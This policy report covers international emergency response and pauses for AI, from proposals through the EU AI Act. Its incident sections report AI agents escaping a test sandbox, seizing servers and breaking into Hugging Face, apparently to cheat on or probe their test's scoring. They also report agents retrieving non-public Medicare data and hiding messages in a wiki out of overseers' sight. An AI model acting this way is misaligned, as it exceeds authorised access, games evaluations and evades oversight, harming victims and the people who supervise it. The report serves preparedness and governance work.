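# Forces, funding and authority committed in advance for international AI emergencies and pauses

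## What an emergency body must do, and what can be committed in advance

An international emergency body for artificial intelligence (AI) would be an organisation through which states respond together to serious harm from an AI system, or halt work on such systems when the danger is urgent. States have built similar bodies for other emergencies, with troops on standby for peacekeeping, money held for epidemics and a right of entry for arms inspectors. These arrangements differ in how much states commit before a crisis. For AI, the practical question is who could act, with what means and on whose order, if a system caused harm across borders tomorrow.

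In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide after a US export-control order. In July the company Hugging Face stopped an intrusion by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Perez observes in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that neither action relied on a regime made for AI.

### Response and pause are different jobs

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, whether through misuse, malfunction or action its operators did not authorise. Incident response means finding the system at fault, containing it and repairing the damage. In an emergency pause, an authority responds to an urgent danger by ordering a temporary, compulsory halt to training, running or releasing specified AI systems.

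A response team deals with one system and the people it has hurt, and the company that built the system will often want the help. A pause restricts companies and states that may have done nothing wrong and that risk falling behind any rival that ignores it. So whoever orders a pause must be able to make them comply, and then check that they have.

*International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals made up to about 2023, found many designs for bodies to enforce restrictions, many of them modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but few for bodies to respond to emergencies. It warned that international countermeasures might come far too slowly once a dangerous system was in use.

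Later work describes enforcing a pause mainly by controlling compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems and the amount of calculation they perform. An authority could limit access to large stocks of advanced chips, monitor the work they do or shut them off, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). Halting new training helps little if the dangerous system already exists, because the authority then has to reach the machines that run it. Rival states also need proof that the other side is complying, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) ties any slowdown to checks on both sides.

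*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a globally enforced, verifiable halt that is ready for when political will exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "pause button" that combines technical containment, regulatory authority and ways to trace compute, but says it does not settle where the political will would come from.

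### From first warning to sustained action

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of what the US federal government must do in an AI emergency. It divides the task into detection (officials receive information about a threat), escalation (they recognise it as a threat and pass it to senior officials) and response (the government intervenes effectively and in time).

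In one of the emergencies invented to find the weak points, a company lets its newest model automate AI research. Safety staff ask for a slowdown, but the leadership refuses because a rival might get there first. Tests can no longer show whether the model is deceiving its overseers, and worried employees do not know whom to call. Under the executive order then in force, the company had to report the results of formal safety tests, but not dangerous abilities noticed by other means. If a report reached the government, a junior official might not know where to send it, and a senior one might not see why a model's ability to do AI research is a security problem.

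Wasil and colleagues propose three actions for the first 48 hours: halt development of the system, secure its weights (the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy and enough chips run the model), and bring AI and security experts together. They think a government may have only days or weeks to respond. Their proposed measures include a hotline with trained staff, auditors inside the companies, regular drills and triggers fixed in advance. Most of these would speed up detection and escalation, but a halt also requires an official with the legal power to order it, and none of the paper's ten summary recommendations would create that power.

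*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes legal duties for companies, again in the United States. Before releasing a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most advanced in existence, a company would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no threat to national security in public use. Any event that weakens a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would then coordinate containment. Afterwards, it would have legal authority to obtain logs, documents and access to the model to find the cause, and to make all relevant companies change their safeguards.

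In Ortega's worked example, an attacker uses a model to write deceptive messages to electricity-grid staff. The company reports this six hours after discovering it and blocks the attacker. The agency warns the grid operators and passes the attacker's details to law enforcement. Its inquiry into causes starts 20 days after the report.

The definition of an incident settles in advance whether an event is serious enough to report, a question that could otherwise take up the first hours. But the regime covers only models in public use, and OpenAI's agents were still in an internal test when they escaped in July 2026. Both of the agency's named authorities also apply after containment. To compel anyone during containment, it would have to rely on whatever emergency powers the government already had.

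Governments have responded to past emergencies within hours or days. Ortega notes that the US aviation regulator closed the country's airspace within an hour of the first strike on the World Trade Center in 2001. At Chernobyl the authorities evacuated the nearest town after 36 hours, and the governor of Pennsylvania announced a partial evacuation about 56 hours after the Three Mile Island meltdown. In each case one government was acting on its own territory, whereas an international body also needs time to get several governments to agree.

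Splitting Wasil and colleagues' "response" into three parts is useful for such a body because each part can be delayed for a different reason. The activation decision releases the resources and may require unanimity, a majority or one official's order. Mobilisation gets people, equipment and money to where they are needed. Sustained action keeps the measure in force until the danger has passed, which for a pause could mean months of inspection.

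Sustained action is easy to neglect. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) explains that containment only halts a system that has escaped control. If responders lift containment before they have removed the threat, such as dormant copies on other machines, they face the same emergency again. China's general emergency law covers the process through recovery and reconstruction, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that a Chinese standards body, TC260, has adopted a framework of this kind for AI.

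### Forces, funding and authority

Pre-committed resources are forces, funding or authority that states have bound themselves in advance to provide in a crisis. A dedicated force consists of named people or equipment kept ready for the body to use. For AI, the people would mostly be engineers who can read a model's logs and examine its internals, using access its developer has agreed to beforehand, and inspectors who can tell what a data centre is running. The body might also need enforcement personnel if a company or state refused to comply. Funding would pay for outside experts and emergency compute, since responders may need their own chips to test a suspect model. Standing authority is the legal power to act in a crisis without a new treaty, mandate or law. The simplest example for AI is the power to order a developer or cloud provider to shut a system down.

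Perez had two language models from different laboratories code 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and the analysis found no stop in roughly 80 percent of them. Where a stop was possible but absent, the gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents that act through software tools. Machine coding is imprecise, but the split suggests that neither a shutdown power nor a team of engineers would be enough alone. Perez also surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven.

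A study of imagined crises supports the same conclusion. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked whether a competent but unprepared government could field a given capability in the time a scenario allows. For 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, it generally could not. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable at once, so a government with only some of them "may effectively hold nothing". Mobilising institutions ranked among the most widely useful capabilities, but it was decisive at tolerable cost in only 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing systems already in use. Mengesha and colleagues stress that the numbers are tentative. They made the ratings themselves, at most two for each capability, and covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list. Still, one would expect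 this pattern if coordination is useful in most crises but sufficient in few.

### From contact list to automatic trigger

States can commit each kind of resource more or less firmly. The weakest arrangement is planning-only. It consists of contact lists, procedures, exercises or pledges, and states must still grant every resource during the crisis. A reserve is firmer because the people, money or legal power already exist and someone only has to release them. The firmest is an automatic trigger, a condition fixed in advance that releases resources or restores a measure without a new vote in favour. The examples below are invented.

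| | Forces | Funding | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list | Phone numbers of AI security engineers in each country | Names of likely donors | A directory of national agencies with shutdown powers |
| Pledge | States promise to lend engineers on request | States promise to pay a share if an emergency occurs | States promise to order shutdowns when the body asks |
| Reserve | Engineers under contract, with clearance and model access | Cash in the body's account, and prepaid compute | A treaty that already lets the body's director order a shutdown |
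| Automatic trigger | Engineers deploy once a model copies itself outside its developer's systems | Money flows once damage passes a fixed sum | A shutdown takes effect at a fixed threshold and lasts until states vote to lift it |

Many organisations are near the top of this table. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which came out of a closed session of 36 experts in London in December 2025, has a section headed "Response capacity exists on paper only". According to that section, plans often go untested, staff may lack training, and doubt about who is in charge wastes time in a crisis. The Future Society recommends that governments move further down the table by adopting emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds, defined roles and access to resources.

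A more automatic response is not always better. A common model is the circuit breaker, the rule that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices swing too violently. Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers suit accidents, where breaking the connection between systems ends the problem, and that governments and companies could install them now without much political difficulty. Against a system that actively resists control, Gruetzemacher prefers a planned series of escalating steps authorised by officials, because the system adapts. Any trigger can also go off by mistake. Perez gives the example of an escalator's stop button, which anyone may press and which can injure riders if pressed without cause.

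An emergency body's operation may also go ahead without advance commitments. A lead state, meaning one with the means and the interest to do most of the work itself, can act regardless of what the body has in reserve. Before crediting a standing arrangement with a success, we therefore have to ask whether a lead state would have acted anyway.

### Whether help comes in time

A body acts in time only if:

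**detection + escalation + decision + mobilisation < time to harm**

The time to harm runs from the start of the incident until nobody can prevent or undo the damage. For a pause, that point might be when a training run ends or a model's weights leak. The inequality is a yardstick devised for this report to compare arrangements.

In a hypothetical incident, irreversible harm occurs after ten days. Detection takes two days and escalation takes one. States then need ten days to agree on a mandate, and the body needs fourteen days to recruit engineers, sign contracts and get access to the model.

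| Commitment made beforehand | Detection | Escalation | Decision | Mobilisation | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact list only | 2 | 1 | 10 | 14 | 27 |
| Ready force | 2 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 14 |
| Standing authority | 2 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| Ready force and standing authority | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

A ready force shortens only mobilisation, so a body that has one but lacks standing authority still arrives four days late. If it has the authority but no ready force, only the decision is faster, and it arrives eight days late. With both, it has five days to spare. Money in hand has much the same effect as a ready force, because the body doesn't have to wait for contributions.

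If the harm took three days instead of ten, every row in the table would fail. Even an automatic trigger that cut decision time to zero would not help, because detection and escalation alone would use up the three days. Gruetzemacher warns that some losses of control could happen faster than people can make decisions, and for those the only useful commitments are ones that take effect as soon as the problem is detected.

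The sum overstates the total time when steps overlap, for example if a body sends its team towards the scene before the vote. Legal authority shortens the decision only if the body can invoke it quickly. A power that needs every member's consent may take as long to use as a new mandate takes to negotiate. A body that arrives in time can still fail to sustain its action, which the inequality does not cover.

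### Evidence from older fields

No international AI body has yet faced this test, so the evidence has to come from peacekeeping, health finance, disaster and cyber relief, and arms control, where states did commit forces, money or authority beforehand. Ortega draws similarly on nuclear power, aviation and the life sciences, because the worst events in those fields could kill thousands of people in a short time. The comparison with peacekeeping or health finance rests instead on how governments behave when asked for help they have promised.

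AI differs from these fields in ways that affect the timing. Software crosses borders faster than soldiers or relief supplies can, and Wasil and colleagues point out that no government can call back a model's weights once they are out. A state can promise its own troops or cash, but private companies hold the AI systems, so it has to get model access from them. Perez adds that control over an AI agent is split among many actors, so stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, and that the system may work around attempts to halt it.

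These differences mostly make past failures more informative about AI emergencies than past successes are. An arrangement that was too slow for a war or an epidemic is unlikely to be quick enough for a fast-moving AI incident, but delivery within weeks is little evidence that an arrangement could deliver within hours.

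## Who responded to the cross-border AI incidents of 2026

Most of the AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 were break-ins by agents that those companies were training or testing. Private firms did nearly all the work of finding, stopping and investigating them, and governments learned of them afterwards. Two cases are documented in enough detail to show how long each step took: the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and a June intrusion into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

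### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards and was running the models as agents in an environment that was supposed to have no open internet access. The agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's servers. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The dates for Hugging Face's side come from its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the IT company noze of the longer account that Hugging Face released on 27 July.

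| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | A team inside OpenAI sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal server, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
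| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about other activity leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
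| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the likely attackers and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes this public |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, publish theirs |

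OpenAI had three opportunities to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Its response to the 5 July alert is the hardest to excuse, because by then staff knew that agents had seized a server. They fixed the weaknesses they had found and restarted the tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together.

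OpenAI learned almost by accident that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July to have some stolen credentials revoked, and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true only of the 19 July alert about a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed nothing until after somebody had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

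### Who did the work, and who paid

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and contained it on its own servers, though not especially quickly. Several layers of its security system had picked up signals, according to noze, but the system ranked them too low for anyone to connect them during the attack.

During the investigation, Hugging Face gave its attack logs to leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It estimated that it then did in hours work that would usually take days. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access to its models. This case suggests that an emergency body's engineers would need such access on the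 first day of a crisis, and the body could arrange it in advance.

OpenAI handled containment on its own systems. By 23 July its staff reported that they had shut down every job using the research model's family, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On 29 July, six days after the staff's report, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, even though it owned the machines and had strong reasons to complete the shutdown. Foreign inspectors checking a shutdown would start with much less control over the machines than OpenAI had.

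OpenAI invited METR and Redwood to provide an outside view. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), spending six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents posted on a message board OpenAI had not authorised. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

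*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI and METR agree, but OpenAI said in July that the agents were after the answers, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

The terms of the visit limit what this evidence can show. OpenAI chose the period under review and could remove non-public information from the text, although METR reports that the text discloses every important removal. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also admit they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. Most importantly here, their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies, so OpenAI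 is the only source for what its staff noticed and when.

Each organisation paid for its own response. Hugging Face hired forensic specialists, and OpenAI's lawyers retained the security company CrowdStrike, among others. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive called for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences.

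The larger expense came later, when OpenAI began searching its old records for other breaches. By October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search and using about 7,000 specialised chips, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, a month of searching costs about US$15 million, which OpenAI can afford but a smaller developer might not. Neither company mentions any public or international fund that would have helped pay.

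The US government played a small part, as far as the public record shows. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. An official told Reuters that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (carried by Fox Business, *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*). On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI to request their own briefing. OpenAI's list of those who took part in its response includes lawyers, security firms and researchers, but no national or international government body.

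*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a paper by the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that policymakers and the public depend on voluntary disclosure to learn about the incident. Yet this was an easy case for a government because both companies were American, they cooperated within a day of finding the connection, and the attack had already ended.

### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case crossed a border, and the victim was the Australian government. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending got into the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI says the agent reached no personal health records.

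OpenAI found the Medicare breach in August, while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face affair. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response using emails and text messages that the Australian government later tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Agency staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox on the afternoon of the 11th and began to verify it after the weekend, on the 14th. The Prime Minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

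In Australian time, the government had no notice for 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI did not know about it for up to 54 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew but had not told the victim. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is better to inform, even with partial information."

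Australia responded with a task force and a review of government systems, and its ministers are considering compulsory reporting of AI incidents. By then the intrusion was over, so the agency could only fix the vulnerability and find out what the AI agent had taken.

### Other breaches

By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents had acted in ways nobody intended. In one incident, agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or a regulator, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European Commission has confirmed that it received an incident report but will not say when the report arrived.

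Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It told the Australian inquiry that it had since reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of an Australian government site. METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the findings.

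### The pauses that companies imposed on themselves

No authority ordered an emergency pause over these break-ins. The companies stopped some of their own work and chose what to stop and for how long.

The August pause was broader than the July shutdown, which covered one research model and its relatives. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported a comparable step on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had stopped outside security tests of its models and, for several weeks, paused the training environments it considered riskier.

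OpenAI's September pause went furthest. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and the company stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models wherever they could use software tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) instead links the decision to incidents over the summer. OpenAI set no end date and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards.

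It is unclear whether that pause has ended. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the Australian inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI now monitors models live during tests, and that this let it report a breach in New South Wales within 48 hours the week before. Some agents were therefore still running in September, but they may have been less capable models, or the breach may have come before the pause.

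OpenAI also shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions show that a large developer can stop valuable work within days when its management wants to, but they provide much less evidence about a pause that management does not want. The companies' own statements are the main evidence that any of these pauses took place as described, so a rival deciding whether to stop as well would have had to trust those statements.

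### When an incident should go to other governments

None of the companies had an agreed rule for when a domestic incident concerns other countries. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, by Gomez and Machado, proposes one with eight criteria, applied in order. The first two are filters. Under the third, certain incidents go straight to other governments before anyone has confirmed harm, because the time to intervene is short and no single party can see the whole danger. The verdicts on the Hugging Face case below are this report's reading of the published facts, not Gomez and Machado's.

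| Criterion | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| 1. AI helped to cause the incident | Yes. Agents carried out the whole intrusion |
| 2. The incident is not in an excluded area, such as military use | Yes. It began in a company's test |
| 3. It involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of the developer's control | Yes, loss of control. Escalate at once |
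| 4. It belongs to a pattern and needs assessing as part of one | Yes, with the wiki and Medicare cases, though nobody had connected them in July |
| 5. The harm is severe enough on a five-level scale | Probably not. The agents reached five datasets of test solutions, and customers' models were unharmed |
| 6. Containing it requires coordination across borders | No. Two American companies managed it |
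| 7. It causes irreversible harm beyond the country affected | None reported |
| 8. It is a near miss that exposes a risk other developers or countries share | Yes. Issue an alert |

Under the third criterion, OpenAI should have escalated by 5 July, when its staff found that agents had taken over a server. That was six days before the break-in and 15 days before OpenAI knew it had harmed anyone. The other criteria would have produced an alert at most. One could argue for escalating on 26 May, but agents slipping past a network restriction is less obviously a loss of control.

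Gomez and Machado compared their criteria with the reporting rules in the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. They conclude that a rule that applies only once harm is confirmed will detect some incidents too late, because the developer who sees the first sign often cannot see the damage downstream. OpenAI acted as if it were under such a rule when it delayed reporting the Medicare breach to gather facts. Gomez and Machado also find that rules written for single events miss harm that builds up over many small ones, and that legal tests such as an infringement of fundamental rights are hard to apply under time pressure. They suggest agreeing beforehand on measurable substitutes for these tests.

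An early trigger can send officials too many warnings, a drawback the table does not show. If every loss of control counted, one international office could have received OpenAI's hundred-odd notifications and METR's dozens of cases within a few months, most of them about minor damage. Officials may well start to treat such warnings the way OpenAI's on-call staff treated the alert of 27 June. The trigger probably has to be narrower than "loss of control", for instance an agent holding administrator rights that nobody gave it.

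OpenAI has adopted a similar internal procedure. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should pause the activity. The company claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. No outsider has published a check of that claim, and the team had already received alerts in June and July.

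### Where the time went

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| From break-in until OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| From then until OpenAI told the victim | Same day | At least 29 days |
| Total | 9 days | 83 days |

Detection and escalation took almost all the time in both cases. These stages are hard to separate at OpenAI, because its staff had seen the agents misbehave 46 days before the break-in at Hugging Face but had not understood what they saw. Decision and mobilisation were fast by comparison. OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert, but needed another ten days to find every copy of the model.

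Even that would have been slow against these agents. On 11 and 12 July, they took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator control of several groups of servers. Hugging Face was the first to notice, but about 58 hours still passed between the first leak of its credentials and the agents' last action.

A standing team of engineers or a legal power to order shutdowns would have changed little in these cases unless somebody had called on it, and the people who could have done so either did not understand what they saw or kept it to themselves. The missing measure was a duty to report early. But in both cases the developer cooperated once it understood, and the harm was slight. If OpenAI had refused to stop, or the agents had belonged to a company in a hostile state, the decision might have taken longer than any other step, but no incident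 in 2026 tested this.

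## The international arrangements for AI emergencies that exist now

If a developer refused to stop a dangerous system, or ran it in a hostile state, other governments would have few arrangements to turn to. By early December 2026 there was an unfinished alert channel between the United States and China, the European Union's AI Act, two advisory bodies at the United Nations, a network of national testing institutes, and declarations from meetings in Paris and Bridgetown. Of these, only the AI Act lets an authority order a company to remove a model, and only from the EU market. None provides a response team on standby or an emergency fund.

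### The US–China incident channel

The idea of an emergency line for AI between Washington and Beijing dates from a summit at Woodside, California, in November 2023. President Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting one, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the two governments authorised talks. A large American delegation went to Geneva in 2024 to discuss, among other things, AI systems that escape control. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed this danger as academic and turned the discussion to US export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials suspect that any American proposal to limit a capability is a trap.

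The two countries did agree in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but says it showed little interest.

In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release because of its hacking ability. The model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, which led them to hold quiet discussions, before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, about reviving the emergency channel. A senior US official said the channel's form was still undecided. But Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that almost no US policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI.

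Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out chip export controls, which had derailed the talks in Geneva. Trump and Xi reached an agreement within the week. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it in three sentences. The two sides establish an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, plan its next exchange for November, and agree to set up a bilateral channel for communicating about AI incidents.

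The White House published similar terms but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not define "incident". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

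Bessent gave more detail in remarks the Treasury released on 11 November. Either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. But he gave no start date and did not explain how officials would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

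#### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not yet published its own summary when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

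Bessent told CNBC the next day that the leaders had agreed on one substantive point, that no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this appears in no written statement from the talks. The agreement would restrict how armies use AI but would not help anyone respond to an incident.

It is unclear whether officials also held the promised November exchange as a separate meeting. Two days before the summit, the governments had announced no separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe AI only as one subject of the leaders' conversation. There is no public sign that the channel works yet, and neither government appears to have published a trigger for it, a list of its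 staff or rules on what information to share.

#### What the channel would need

How often the two countries would use the channel depends largely on the trigger. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger is an AI agent getting into websites or other online resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's agents had entered Chinese sites in 2026, Triolo's trigger might have led to several calls, but Chan's would probably have led to none because the known damage was slight.

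Triolo also thinks the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who could work from existing AI safety institutes. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, worries about a case that would be hard for these staff. If an American company's agents got into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need a way to assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. A denial by phone would not be enough, because an attacker would also deny it. Logs from the developer would be better evidence, but they could reveal how the model works or what it can break into. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect such information.

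A government also cannot pass on a warning it has not received. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, a hotline in the US Treasury would not have helped during the weeks when OpenAI told no one about the breach.

The American and Chinese armed forces have more developed arrangements. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials met for two days in Washington in early November to discuss crisis communication, and that another working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. But the two militaries were still negotiating an accident-prevention memorandum that China had announced in September. Calls on an existing line may also go unanswered. In February 2023, after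 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

So far the AI channel has survived disputes over trade. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips, and the leaders still met three days later. But the channel's survival may reflect the leaders' personal relationship more than any commitment by the two governments. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Trump told Xi there would never be a problem as long as the two of them were in charge.

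The channel is also unlikely to gain the power to order a pause. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that both leaders want regulations, as Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reported, but at the same summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

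### The EU AI Act's power to withdraw a model

The European Union (EU) has gone further, because its AI Act of 2024 contains legal powers that officials can use without a new agreement. These powers cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026 and does so through its AI Office.

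From the first warning to a recall, the procedure has five steps:

1. The Commission learns of a danger. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission can also act on a developer's incident report or on a complaint from a company that uses the model.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can require the developer to supply documents and information by a set date.
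3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall also takes the model out of use where customers already have it.
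5. If the developer disobeys, Article 101 lets the Commission fine it up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission makes the activation decision. It must inform or consult the member states' representatives at some of these steps, but they cannot veto the outcome. This makes the AI Act the closest thing any international body has to standing authority over AI.

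#### How quickly the Commission could act

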